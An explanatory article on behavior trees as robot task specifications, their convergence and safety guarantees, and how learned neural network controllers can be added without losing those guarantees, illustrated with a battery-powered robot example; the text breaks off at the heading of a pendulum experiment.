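# Behavior trees as task specifications combined with reinforcement learning

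## What is a behavior tree, and where can reinforcement learning enter it?

A behavior tree is a control program for a robot or a video-game character, laid out as a tree. Each leaf checks a condition or carries out an action, and the inner nodes determine which leaf runs. The program evaluates the tree from the top many times a second, so the robot can switch to a more urgent activity at almost any moment. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

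Engineers have usually written both the tree and the controllers at its leaves by hand. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* that reinforcement learning can instead find near-optimal controllers, but that it struggles when rewards are rare and tasks are long, and that it is hard to write a reward that produces the desired behavior. A tree splits a long task into shorter ones, which a learning algorithm can take one at a time.

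### From game characters to robots

Game programmers developed behavior trees in the 2000s because finite state machines, the usual tool at the time, were hard to extend. A finite state machine is a set of modes (patrol, chase, flee) with explicit transitions between them. Each mode contains the rules for leaving it, so each mode depends on the others. Twenty modes allow up to 380 transitions, and a programmer who adds a mode has to recheck all the old ones.

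Behavior trees have no single inventor on record. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, note that much of the early exchange took place in workshops, conference talks and blog posts, and was only partly documented. They pick out as milestones the work of Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, who wrote a dialogue game, and Damian Isla's work on the shooter *Halo 2*.

Most later writers go back to Isla (2005), *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, which called the game's control structure "a hierarchical finite state machine (HFSM) or a behavior tree". It held about 50 behaviors and had to run at least 30 times a second. Some parent nodes had ten to twenty children. Many games chose between children by having each one compute a relevance score and running the one with the highest score. Isla thought that programmers could tune the scores for two or three children,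 but that tuning them for twenty was almost impossible. *Halo 2* mostly used a ranked list with a yes-or-no test for each child. The game ran the first child that passed its test, and a higher-ranked sibling could interrupt it on any later tick. The modern fallback node works in much the same way.

Robotics followed in 2012, when two groups independently proposed behavior trees, one for grasping objects with a robot arm and one for controlling unmanned aircraft (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*). Ögren and Sprague explain the delay by noting that walking to a place or picking up an object is trivial in a virtual world but a research problem in the real one, so game programmers were the first to have a large set of skills that they needed to switch between.

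The name "behavior tree" also refers to a tool unrelated to robot control. Geoff Dromey's behavior trees, first published in 2001, are a diagram notation that software and systems engineers use to turn written requirements into a model of a system. Iovino and colleagues found 297 papers when they searched for the term, and 166 remained after they removed the requirements papers, duplicates and dead links.

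### Ticks, statuses and nodes

Execution starts at the root, which sends a signal called a tick down the tree at a fixed frequency. A node executes only when it receives a tick, and it immediately returns one of three statuses to its parent: Running if its work is under way, Success if it has achieved its goal, or Failure otherwise. An action that takes a minute returns Running on every tick until it ends. Mateas and Stern's early version had no Running status. Iovino and colleagues regard it as essential, because a tree that ticks only when the current action has ended cannot react to a fire alarm during that action.

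A leaf is either an action node or a condition node. An action node issues a command, such as to drive or to close a gripper. A condition node checks whether something is true without changing the world, and returns only Success or Failure.

Inner nodes, which the literature calls control flow nodes, pass the ticks on:

- A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns Running or Failure, whose status it returns as its own. It returns Success only if all its children do. Designers use it when a later step depends on an earlier one, as lifting a cup depends on having grasped it.
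- A fallback node, which game developers call a selector, also goes from left to right, but it stops at the first child that returns Running or Success. It returns Failure only if every child fails. Its children are often different ways of reaching the same result.
- A parallel node ticks all its children at once. With N children and a threshold M that the designer sets, it returns Success when M children have succeeded and Failure when N − M + 1 have failed, since M successes are then out of reach. Otherwise it returns Running. With three children and a threshold of two, two failures are enough to make the node fail.

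Some authors add a fourth type, the decorator, which has one child and alters that child's status or limits its ticks. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes a decorator that returns Failure if its child is still running after a fixed number of seconds.

Ögren and Sprague write the same rules as mathematics. A behavior tree is a pair (*u*, *r*), where *u* is a controller that maps the state *x* of the robot and its surroundings to a control command, and *r* maps *x* to Running, Success or Failure. Take two trees (*u*₁, *r*₁) and (*u*₂, *r*₂). Their sequence is the tree

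(*u*₀, *r*₀) = (*u*₂, *r*₂) wherever *r*₁(*x*) = Success, and (*u*₁, *r*₁) everywhere else.

A fallback is defined like a sequence, with Failure in place of Success. Either combination is again a pair of a controller and a status function, so a subtree can be used anywhere a leaf can. Each leaf also has an operating region, the set of states in which it is in control.

In this formulation the status depends only on the present state, so while the third child of a fallback node is running, the node keeps ticking the first and second. If either stops failing, the third child receives no more ticks and stops, which is called preemption. This rechecking gives a behavior tree most of its ability to react.

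Rechecking can also make an agent repeat a step it has finished. Iovino and colleagues mention an agent that follows a path of waypoints. When it reaches the first one, the action "go to waypoint 1" returns Success because the distance is small. As the agent leaves for the second waypoint, the distance to the first grows, the first action no longer returns Success, and the sequence node sends the agent back to the first waypoint.

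A sequence node with memory avoids this. It records which children have succeeded and skips them until the whole sequence has ended in Success or Failure. A fallback node with memory does the same for children that have failed. Colledanchise and Ögren show that a designer can get the same effect from ordinary nodes with some extra conditions. They recommend memory only where no unexpected event can undo finished work, such as on a production line where operators ensure that nothing changes between picking up a part and placing it.

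### A robot with a battery

A very small tree is enough to see these rules at work:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Battery above 20%?
│   └── Charge
└── Go to goal
```

The robot moves along a straight line, with its charger at 0 m and its goal at 10 m. Driving one metre uses 5% of a full battery. The tree ticks ten times a second and the robot drives at one metre per second, so each tick of driving covers 10 cm and uses half a percentage point of charge. The Charge action first drives the robot back to the charger if it is not already there. It then adds one percentage point per tick and returns Success when the battery reaches 100%.

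When the robot starts at 0 m with 100% battery, the sequence node ticks the fallback node, which ticks the condition. The condition returns Success, so the fallback node returns Success without ticking Charge. The sequence node then ticks Go to goal, which starts driving and returns Running. The next 99 ticks follow the same path. The robot arrives with 50% left, and on the following tick Go to goal and the tree both return Success.

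**Start at 0 m with 10%.** Now the condition returns Failure and the fallback node ticks Charge, which returns Running. The sequence node returns Running too and never reaches Go to goal. After eleven ticks the battery stands at 21%. What follows is less sensible:

| Tick | Position | Battery | Condition | Leaf in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0 m | 21.0% | Success | Go to goal |
| 13 | 0.1 m | 20.5% | Success | Go to goal |
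| 14 | 0.2 m | 20.0% | Failure | Charge (driving back) |
| 15 | 0.1 m | 19.5% | Failure | Charge (driving back) |
| 16 | 0.0 m | 19.0% | Failure | Charge (charging) |
| 17 | 0.0 m | 20.0% | Failure | Charge (charging) |
| 18 | 0.0 m | 21.0% | Success | Go to goal |

The robot begins tick 18 in the same state as tick 12, so it repeats the loop every 0.6 seconds and never gets more than 20 cm from the charger. Colledanchise and Ögren discuss almost the same tree and call the effect chattering. Isla had called it dithering in game characters, and a more general name is branch oscillation. Colledanchise and Ögren fix it by changing the condition so that a robot that has begun to charge continues to 100%. A fallback node with memory would also work here, because it would stay with Charge until Charge returned Success. The robot would then set off with a full battery and arrive with half its charge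 left.

Suppose the robot starts at the 5 m mark with 40% charge. The remaining 5 m take 25%, so it could reach the goal with 15% to spare. After 40 ticks it reaches the 9 m mark with 20% left. The condition requires more than 20%, so it returns Failure, Charge takes over, and the robot turns around one metre from the goal. Driving the 9 m back to the charger would take 45%, so the battery runs out after 4 m and the robot stops for good at the 5 m mark.

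All the nodes have worked as defined. Colledanchise and Ögren say that their own version of the tree keeps the battery from running out as long as the main task keeps the robot close enough to the charger to return on a 20% charge. Here the robot can travel only 4 m on a 20% charge, and the goal is 10 m from the charger.

With memory, the sequence node would have skipped the battery check after the first tick, and the robot would have driven on to the goal in this run. But a robot that left the charger with 25% battery would then drive 5 m without another check and be stranded there, whereas the tree that rechecks the battery turns it around after 1 m and gets it home with 15%.

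### Where training can take over

Researchers usually state a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, a reward, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the battery robot, the state can be position and charge together. Position alone is not enough, because a robot at 5 m can drive on with 40% charge but not with an empty battery. The actions are motor commands, and the reward might be 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

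A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes by drawing at random with set probabilities. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as the goal, an empty battery or a time limit. Over many episodes the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 100 ticks ahead is worth about 0.37 now, so the robot gains by arriving sooner.

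By this definition, the battery tree is already a policy, since it maps every combination of position and charge to a motor command. A person specified all of its parts in advance, but training can determine some of them instead, at four places in the tree.

The most obvious place for reinforcement learning is the leaf policy, the controller that an action node runs. Rietz and colleagues train the Move, Grasp and Place controllers of a small warehouse robot that must deliver items without getting in the way of a forklift.

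Reinforcement learning can also enter at a fallback node, where a learned ranking of the node's children replaces their fixed left-to-right order. In one experiment that Colledanchise and Ögren describe, an agent in a burning building learns whether to save a victim, use an extinguisher or move to the next room.

Training can also supply a condition or its threshold. In the battery tree, it might replace the 20% threshold with a learned value, or replace the comparison with a neural network that predicts whether the charge will last. Iovino and colleagues cite a method that learns the value of each child of a fallback node in each state, then builds new condition nodes from those values so that each child runs when it is the best option.

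Finally, the tree can stay out of the control loop and provide a reward during training that depends on the statuses of the tree's nodes. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs* (2026) introduces a "masking reward behavior tree", which computes the reward for a chain of object-handling subtasks and also rules out certain actions during those subtasks.

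## What does the mathematics of behavior trees guarantee, and on what assumptions?

In the battery example, each node did what its programmer intended, but the robot never got away from its charger, so correct nodes alone do not guarantee a correct tree. Since 2014, Petter Ögren and his colleagues at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm have worked out what other conditions are needed to prove that a tree keeps a robot safe or brings it to its goal.

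### Regions of the state space

Ögren and Sprague start from the pair (*u*, *r*) of a controller and a status function. Since *r* assigns one status to every state, it divides the set *X* of all states into three regions. The tree returns Success in the success region *S*, Failure in the failure region *F*, and Running in the running region *R*. A condition node never returns Running, so its running region is empty.

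The regions of a sequence node follow from those of its children. With two children,

*S*₀ = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂
*F*₀ = *F*₁ ∪ (*S*₁ ∩ *F*₂)
*R*₀ = *R*₁ ∪ (*S*₁ ∩ *R*₂),

where ∩ means "in both sets" and ∪ means "in at least one". The last line, for example, means that the sequence is running if its left child is running, or if the left child has succeeded and the right child is running. For a fallback node, *S* and *F* change places in all three lines.

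For the battery robot, write *p* for the position in metres and *b* for the charge in percent. The rules then give the regions of every node:

| Node | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery above 20%? | *b* > 20 | *b* ≤ 20 | never |
| Charge | *b* = 100 | never | *b* < 100 |
| Fallback | *b* > 20 | never | *b* ≤ 20 |
| Go to goal | *p* = 10 | never | *p* < 10 |
| Whole tree | *b* > 20 and *p* = 10 | never | all other states |

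The whole tree never returns Failure. A robot that runs out of battery between the charger and the goal stays in the running region, so an operator who watches only the status would see nothing wrong.

### Which leaf is in control

The regions of a subtree depend only on what is inside it. Whether it gets to act also depends on its neighbors. Ögren and Sprague therefore define the influence region *I* of a node, the set of states in which its design can make a difference to the robot. They compute it from the top of the tree down:

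- The influence region of the root is *X*.
- The leftmost child of any node has the same influence region as its parent.
- Any other child of a sequence node has influence in those states of its left neighbor's influence region where that neighbor returns Success.
- Any other child of a fallback node has influence in those states of its left neighbor's influence region where that neighbor returns Failure.

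A node's operating region is then Ω = *I* ∩ *R*, the set of states in which the node has influence and returns Running. Ögren and Sprague prove that the operating regions of the leaves never overlap, and that together with *S*₀ and *F*₀ of the whole tree they cover all of *X*. So exactly one leaf is in control in every state in which the tree is running.

The battery condition has no running region, so it never operates. The charge action has influence at *b* ≤ 20, where the condition fails, and operates throughout that region. The go-to-goal action has influence at *b* > 20 and operates there until *p* = 10.

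The design error is already visible in these regions. Charge returns Success only at 100%, but its influence region ends at 20%, so nothing it does between 20% and 100% affects the robot's behavior.

### Safety and success in small trees

The first proofs concerned trees with two children. *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2014) treats each tick as a jump from a state *x* to a new state *f*(*x*) and defines three properties.

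- A tree is **finite-time successful** if it has a set of starting states, its region of attraction, and a time limit τ such that every run from that set reaches the success region within τ and does not leave the set on the way.
- A tree is **safe** with respect to a set *O* of obstacle states and a set *I* of starting states if no run that begins in *I* ever enters *O*. (This *I* is a choice of the designer and has nothing to do with influence regions.)
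- A tree is **safeguarding** with margin *d* if it is safe, is finite-time successful from everywhere in *I*, and has a success region that *I* surrounds with a border of width *d*. Any state within distance *d* of a success state then belongs to *I*.

A tree is called efficient if τ is small and robust if its region of attraction is large. Robustness in this sense covers a robot that starts in an awkward position or is pushed into one, but not a robot that misjudges its position.

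Colledanchise and Ögren prove that a sequence is safe if its left child is safeguarding with margin *d* and its right child changes the state by less than *d* per tick. In the 2014 paper's example, the left child keeps an unmanned aircraft above 1000 ft and the right child flies the mission. While the left child returns Success, the aircraft is in that child's success region, away from the ground. When the right child takes the aircraft out of that region, a single tick moves it less than *d*, so it lands in *I*, from which the left child can recover.

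If the mission controller lowers the aircraft by less than 50 ft per tick, the guard must be able to recover from any altitude between 950 and 1000 ft. The state also includes speed, so the guard must be able to recover from a steep dive through 1000 ft if the mission controller can produce one.

The result assumes nothing else about the mission controller, which may be learned or badly written. But the result also holds for an aircraft that bounces along the 1000 ft line forever and never flies its mission.

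A fallback node preserves finite-time success and enlarges the region from which the tree succeeds. For example, a car's fallback node might have lane following as its first child and overtaking as its second. If overtaking always ends in a state from which lane following can succeed, the combined tree succeeds from the regions of attraction of both controllers, within the sum of their time limits. Robert Burridge and colleagues used this argument for robot controllers in general in 1999, and pictured it as a series of funnels, each emptying into the next.

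The argument also needs a condition that the 2014 lemma does not state. The overtaking controller runs only if lane following returns Failure, so if lane following returns Running behind a parked truck, the car waits there. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) adds the missing condition that the left child may return Running or Success only in states from which it will succeed. A robot arm's grasping controller violates this condition if it keeps returning Running while it pushes the object away, and it then blocks every fallback option to its right.

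For a sequence to succeed, Sprague and Ögren require the left child's success region to be exactly the set of states from which the right child succeeds, and the right child must not leave that set. The battery robot does not meet these conditions, because its left child succeeds at 21% charge and the robot cannot drive 10 m on 21%.

Colledanchise and Ögren also explain that a tree can chatter at the boundary between two operating regions if the controllers on both sides push the state toward that boundary. If either controller pushes the state away, the tree won't chatter. At the charger, Charge raises the battery level toward 20% from below and Go to goal lowers it toward 20% from above, so the tree can chatter there.

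### The convergence theorem

Ögren and Sprague proved a more general result in 2022 for trees of any size and shape. The designer numbers the leaves from 1 to *N* in the order in which they should take control as the task progresses, which may differ from their order in the drawing. For instance, if the children of a fallback node create the conditions needed by their left neighbors, the task progresses from right to left.

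Each leaf *i* then has a convergence set

*C*ᵢ = (Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ω_N ∪ *S*₀) ∩ *C̄*.

It contains the leaf's own operating region, those of all later leaves, and the success region of the whole tree. The set *C̄* represents any outside restriction, such as staying in a safe area that a larger tree has already secured. Without such a restriction, *C̄* is *X*.

A set is invariant under a controller if a run that starts in the set, with that controller in charge, never leaves it. The theorem has two premises:

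1. For every leaf *i*, the set *C*ᵢ is invariant under the leaf's controller *u*ᵢ.
2. There is a time τ such that the state never stays in any single operating region for longer than τ.

From every starting state in *C*₁, the state then reaches *S*₀ within a time of *N*τ.

To prove this, suppose the state is in Ωᵢ, so leaf *i* is in control. The state must leave Ωᵢ within τ, and because *C*ᵢ is invariant, it can go only to the operating region of a later leaf or to *S*₀. Each switch between leaves therefore moves to a later one, and since there are finitely many leaves, the state must eventually reach *S*₀.

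Ögren and Sprague also assume that the robot's motion has exactly one solution from each starting state. This can fail in continuous time, because the command can jump when control passes from one leaf to another, and equations with such jumps may have several solutions or none.

The theorem also lets a designer treat a whole subtree as one leaf with one operating region, prove convergence at that level, and analyze the inside of the subtree separately. *C̄* links the two proofs.

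For a sequence node, the convergence sets require everything to the left of child *i* to stay achieved while child *i* works. Ögren and Sprague list the sets for a robot that has to bring an object to a goal area. While it drives to the object, it must stay in the safe area and keep a proper battery level. While it carries the object, it must also keep the object in its gripper. Driving drains the battery, so the robot can meet the battery requirement only if each trip is short enough.

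Rietz and colleagues restate the theorem with a different formula. They build *C*ᵢ from the operating regions with *j* > *i*, which leaves out the leaf's own region, while the 2022 original uses *j* ≥ *i*. Under the restated version, both premises can hold while the robot goes back and forth between two regions forever. Suppose leaf 1 moves the state into Ω₂, and leaf 2 moves it straight back into Ω₁. Without leaf 2's own region, *C*₂ is just *S*₀, and leaf 2 keeps that set invariant as long as it does nothing once the task is complete.

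The formula looks like a slip, because each set that Rietz and colleagues write out for their warehouse robot includes the leaf's own region, and their training procedure also uses *j* ≥ *i*.

### Why the battery robot turns back

If Charge is numbered 1 and Go to goal is numbered 2, then *C*₁ is the set of all states, and Charge cannot leave it. *C*₂ consists of the operating region of Go to goal and the success region, which together are all states with *b* > 20.

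Go to goal does not keep this set invariant, because two ticks of driving take the battery from 21% back to 20% and the robot into the operating region of Charge. The robot never spends more than 0.4 seconds in either region during the loop, so the time limit is not the problem.

Reversing the numbering of the leaves does not help, because Charge would then have to keep the battery at or below 20% until the robot had reached the goal, and a working charger raises it above 20%. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a tree that violates them may still succeed from some states, as this one does with a full battery.

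The trip uses 50% of the battery, but the robot needs more than that when it sets off, because the condition must still hold when it arrives. What happens depends on the charge with which it leaves the charger:

| Charge on departure | What happens |
|---|---|
| above 20%, up to 40% | The robot turns around at 20%, gets back to the charger and enters the loop. |
| above 40%, up to 70% | It turns around at 20%, more than 4 m from the charger, and runs out of power on the way back. |
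| above 70% | It reaches the goal with more than 20% left. |

With the original condition, Charge always hands over at 21%, in the first row.

The repair mentioned earlier, charging until the battery is full, needs a charging flag that turns on when the battery falls to 20% and off when it reaches 100%. The condition becomes "battery above 20% and not charging". The flag must be part of the state because the status function depends only on the current state. With the new condition, the influence region of Charge extends to 100%, and its success region now affects the tree's behavior.

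A proof still needs a restriction on where the robot may start, and *C̄* can supply it. Let *C̄* contain these states:

- While Charge is in control, the robot is either at the charger or has at most 20% and enough charge to drive back, which means *b* ≥ 5*p*.
- While Go to goal is in control, or once the task is complete, the robot has enough charge to arrive with more than 20%, which means *b* > 70 − 5*p*.

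Each metre toward the goal uses five percentage points of charge and lowers the required charge by the same amount, so Go to goal never leaves *C̄*. The same holds for each metre back to the charger. When charging ends, the robot is at 0 m with 100% charge, well above the 70% it needs. Go to goal therefore keeps its new convergence set invariant.

Charge takes at most 14 seconds, since driving back from 4 m takes 4 seconds and filling an empty battery takes 10. Go to goal takes at most 10 seconds. With τ = 14 seconds and two leaves, the theorem gives a limit of 28 seconds for every start in *C̄*. The robot that began at the charger with 10% battery now spends 9 seconds charging and 10 seconds driving.

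A robot that starts at the charger with 60% charge and the flag off still runs out of power. This starting state lies outside *C̄*, and charging to full doesn't help because the robot sets off before it has charged. To cover this case, the designer would have to raise the threshold or make it depend on the distance to the goal.

### Trees built backward from the goal

Checking invariance leaf by leaf is laborious, and one method of construction makes it easier. In backward chaining, the designer starts with a goal condition and replaces it with a small fallback node. This node first checks the condition and, if the check fails, runs an action that makes the condition true. The action has preconditions, and the designer replaces each of them in the same way until no action is left to add. A shortened version of Sprague and Ögren's example looks like this:

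```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── In safe area?
│   └── Go to safe area
└── Fallback
    ├── Object at goal?
    └── Sequence
        ├── Fallback
        │   ├── Object in gripper?
        │   └── Grasp object
        ├── Fallback
        │   ├── Near goal?
        │   └── Go to goal
        └── Place object
```

An action's postcondition is the condition it is meant to make true. For Go to goal, this is "near goal". An action's active constraint conditions (ACCs) are the conditions, other than its own preconditions, that must stay true for it to keep running. For Go to goal, these are "in safe area" and "object in gripper". If the robot drops the object on the way, "object in gripper" becomes false and the tree goes back to Grasp object.

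In 2020 Ögren proved a convergence theorem for trees of this design. It requires each action to reach its postconditions in finite time without violating its ACCs, and a designer can read these constraints directly off the tree. Sprague and Ögren express the ACC requirement through the domain of attraction, a set of states from which the action reaches its goal in finite time without leaving the set. If the ACCs hold throughout this set, the action cannot violate them.

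Alternatives under one fallback node can end up handing control back and forth. The robot with the object can, as a last resort, ask another agent to place it. Ögren and Sprague require the robot's own subtree for grasping and carrying to keep returning Failure while this option runs. Otherwise the subtree could become available again, take over and fail, and the cycle could repeat.

Rietz and colleagues point out that the 2020 result covers only backward chained trees. The 2022 theorem covers all trees, but the designer has to find the order of the leaves. In a backward chained tree, numbering the leaves from left to right gives this order.

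### When going back is part of the plan

None of these results allows a return to an earlier leaf, but many useful robots do return to one. A lawnmower may recharge several times before it finishes the lawn, and each trip to the charger takes it out of the convergence set of its mowing leaf. Sprague and Ögren describe their 2023 theorem as the first general one to allow such cycles.

The analysis divides each operating region into three parts by what the designer knows about the leaf. Outside the leaf's domain of attraction, the leaf's behavior is unknown, so the state might move into any neighboring set. Inside the domain, the state can move only to neighboring sets that overlap the domain. Once the state reaches the leaf's goal inside the operating region, it stays there.

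These possible moves are the arrows of a graph whose points are the parts. Wherever the arrows form a cycle, Sprague and Ögren merge all the points on it into one group. The merged graph has no cycles, so the 2022 argument applies with groups in place of leaves. If the state leaves each group other than the final goal groups within a time *T*, it reaches a goal within *T* times the number of these other groups.

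An example is a robot that surveys a long path. When its battery drops below 20%, it goes home, charges fully, returns to the path and continues. Going home, charging, returning and surveying form a single group. The robot eventually leaves this group if the path has finite length and lies close enough to the charger. The theorem then gives a bound of 3*T*, where *T* has to be long enough for the whole survey, including all recharging.

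The theorem assumes that a cycle ends, and the designer has to justify this assumption for each robot. The surveying robot covers more of the path in every round, but the original battery robot makes no progress from one round to the next, so it will never leave its group.

Sprague and Ögren's definition also lets a leaf have an empty domain of attraction, so the analysis can include a neural network controller even if nothing has been proved about it.

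Setbacks can also happen by chance, for example when a gripper slips or a person moves the object. Ögren and Sprague cite a result for *N* leaves that each make the intended transition with a probability of at least *p* > 0. The expected number of transitions before success is then at most *N*/*p*ᴺ. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every setback sends the robot back to the start and it needs *N* good transitions in a row. With *p* = 0.9, the bound is about 6 transitions for four leaves and about 29 for ten.

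The bound requires every attempt to have the same minimum chance of success. A leaf that always fails from one state violates this assumption, and retrying it from that state does not help.

### What the proofs take as given

- **The tree has access to the true state.** Both *u* and *r* are functions of the state itself, not of a sensor reading. Suppose the battery gauge reads three points too high. A robot that is 4 m from the charger when the gauge shows 20% has only 17% left. It drives back 3.4 m and stops 0.6 m short of the charger, although the calculation with *C̄* had cleared it to return.
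- **The conditions are exact.** In the mathematics a condition cannot be wrong, because the success region is by definition the set of states in which the node returns Success. If "object at goal" returns Success while the object lies on the floor, the theorem still holds, but the set that the robot reaches is not the one that the designer had in mind. A learned classifier in place of a condition makes such errors a matter of course.
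- **Each leaf finishes in finite time.** The limit τ must hold for every state in the leaf's operating region from which a run might continue, not just on average. A policy that reaches its postcondition in 99 of 100 test runs and hovers beside the object in the last one has no such τ.
- **Each leaf keeps its convergence set invariant.** This depends on the rest of the tree as well as on the leaf, so a designer who adds or moves a branch may have to check old leaves again. A policy that learns only to reach its own postcondition has no reason to respect the set, and training has to bring it in from outside.

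## Can a neural network controller be added without losing those guarantees?

The convergence theorem requires every leaf to leave its operating region within a known time and to stay inside its convergence set. Engineers can rarely prove either property for a neural network. In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018; final version 2022), Sprague and Ögren therefore place the network between two controllers that have proofs, and prove nothing about the network itself.

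The designer starts with a hand-built controller that is known to reach the goal, although it may be slow or waste energy. The network may do the task better most of the time. This subtree takes the place of the hand-built leaf:

```
Sequence
├── Safety controller
├── Fallback
│   ├── Running cost too high?
│   └── Data-driven controller
└── Model-based controller
```

The data-driven controller is the neural network, and the model-based controller is the old hand-built one. The running cost is a quantity that accumulates during the task, such as elapsed time or effort, and the designer sets a limit on it.

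While the robot is clear of danger, the safety controller returns Success and the network may run until the cost reaches its limit. The condition then returns Success, so the fallback node does too, and the model-based controller takes over. The fallback node can therefore return Success either because the robot is at the goal or because the cost has reached its limit.

### Three operating regions

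Let *O* be the set of unsafe states, *G* the goal and *C* the set of states in which the cost has reached its limit. The safety controller returns Failure exactly in *O*, and the cost condition returns Success exactly in *C*. The network and the model-based controller return Success exactly in *G* and never return Failure. A superscript c marks the complement, so *G*ᶜ contains every state outside the goal.

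Sprague and Ögren number the safety controller 1, the network 4 and the model-based controller 5. The operating regions follow from the tree:

- The safety controller has influence everywhere and acts wherever it has not yet succeeded, so Ω₁ = *S*₁ᶜ.
- The network has influence where the safety controller returns Success and the cost condition returns Failure. It runs there until it reaches the goal, so Ω₄ = *S*₁ ∩ (*C* ∪ *G*)ᶜ.
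- The fallback node succeeds if the cost is too high or the robot is at the goal. The model-based controller then takes over, so Ω₅ = *S*₁ ∩ (*C* ∪ *G*).

This version of the definition also assigns a leaf to the states in which the whole tree returns Success or Failure, so Ω₁ includes *O*, Ω₅ includes *G*, and the three regions cover every state. The task and the budget fix *O*, *G* and *C*, and the designer chooses *S*₁.

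### The assumptions

The first theorem in the paper needs four assumptions about these regions:

- The safety controller is safeguarding and can recover from every state outside *O*, bringing the robot into *S*₁ within a time τ₁.
- The cost is part of the state. Unless the robot reaches the goal first, the cost reaches the limit *J* within a time *T* and stays at or above *J* from then on.
- The model-based controller is finite-time successful from a known region *B*₅, with a time limit of τ₅ for reaching *G*.
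- *S*₁ = *G* ∪ *B*₅, so the safety controller hands over only at the goal or where the model-based controller would succeed.

The assumption that recovery is possible from every state outside *O* holds only if *O* contains every state from which an accident is unavoidable. For example, a cart rolling at full speed toward a wall one metre away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time, so its state must belong to *O*.

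A border of recoverable states must also surround the region *S*₁. Sprague and Ögren describe such a border, but their formal definition only requires *S*₁ to be a smaller set inside *O*ᶜ. The two sets could therefore share part of their boundary, and the network could cross it directly into *O*. In continuous time a border of any width is enough, but a robot that ticks at a fixed rate needs the margin *d* that Colledanchise and Ögren used for their safe sequence.

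The last assumption confines the network to states from which the hand-built controller could finish the task. Any faster route the network finds must stay within those states.

### Why repeated rescues do not break the time bound

Under these assumptions, a robot that starts anywhere outside *O* never enters *O* and reaches the goal within

τ₀ = *T* + τ₁ + τ₅.

The sum includes τ₁ only once, although the safety controller may have to step in many times. Suppose a robot has to cross a platform, with *T* = 60 seconds, τ₁ = 5 seconds and τ₅ = 40 seconds. A badly trained network drives the robot toward the edge for three seconds, the safety controller takes two seconds to bring it back, and the network drives it toward the edge again. The battery robot got stuck at its charger in the same kind of loop.

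The cycle of excursions and rescues ends because the cost is part of the state and keeps growing whichever leaf is in control. The 60-second budget therefore includes every excursion and every rescue. After twelve rounds of five seconds, the robot can no longer reach any state in Ω₄. In the worst case, a rescue has just begun when the budget runs out, and it ends by second 65. The model-based controller then starts inside *B*₅ and stays there. Since *B*₅ lies inside *S*₁, the safety controller does not interrupt again, and the robot arrives by second 105.

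If the clock restarted after each rescue, the robot could go back and forth forever, avoiding accidents but never crossing the platform. In terms of Sprague and Ögren's 2023 theorem, the network and the safety controller form a cycle, and the budget gives the designer reason to believe that the cycle ends.

The theorem has no rule for resetting the clock, so a robot that crosses the platform a hundred times would permanently lose the use of its network after the first minute. The designer can reset the clock for each new crossing, which then has its own bound of 105 seconds, but has to choose the trigger carefully. If the clock resets whenever the robot is at the starting point, and the safety controller sends the robot back there, the network gets another minute after every rescue.

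### A safety region with two sizes

Few designers know *B*₅ exactly, so the equality *S*₁ = *G* ∪ *B*₅ is hard to establish. A second theorem replaces it with a small region *S*₁′ inside *G* ∪ *B*₅ and a large region *S*₁″ that contains *G* ∪ *B*₅. The tree checks the large region until the state leaves it, then runs the safety controller until the state enters the small region, and then goes back to checking the large one.

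The battery robot's charging flag works the same way. The gap between the two regions prevents rapid switching at the boundary, and the designer needs only an inner and an outer estimate of *B*₅. The theorem's bound is still *T* + τ₁ + τ₅.

Its proof has a gap. The network could move to a part of *S*₁″ outside *B*₅ and stay there until the budget runs out. The safety controller would not act, because the state is still in *S*₁″, and the model-based controller would take over in a state from which nobody has shown that it succeeds. If the state then leaves *S*₁″, the safety controller brings it back to *S*₁′ and the next attempt succeeds, possibly after the promised time. If the state gets stuck inside *S*₁″, the robot never reaches the goal.

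The proof covers only the case in which the model-based controller takes over directly after a rescue. It would also cover the other cases if the tree switched to *S*₁′ once when the budget ran out, so that the safety controller first brought the state into *B*₅ or the goal.

### What the budget has to measure

In their example Sprague and Ögren let the cost grow at the rate

*L* = α + (1 − α)*u*²,

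where *u* is the control command and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the cost is simply elapsed time. With α = 0 it is a measure of effort.

For any α above 0, the cost grows at a rate of at least α, whatever the network does. It therefore reaches the limit *J* after at most *J*/α, which is a valid *T*. With *J* = 10 and α = 0.1, the network can run for at most 100 time units.

The assumption fails when α = 0, because a network that outputs no force adds nothing to the cost and so never uses up its budget. If the task is to swing up a pendulum that hangs at rest, the pendulum stays there, the model-based controller never takes over, and the tree returns Running forever. Very small forces cause nearly the same problem, since a constant command of 0.01 would take 100,000 time units to use up a budget of 10.

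When α is between 0 and 1, the safety controller's commands also use up the budget. With α = 0.5, a braking command of 2 uses it up five times as fast as no command, so each hard rescue shortens the network's remaining time. Budgeting elapsed time instead avoids this and makes the moment of the switch predictable. Other quantities also work if they can't stop growing, such as the energy use of a robot whose computer always draws power.

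### The pendulum experiment

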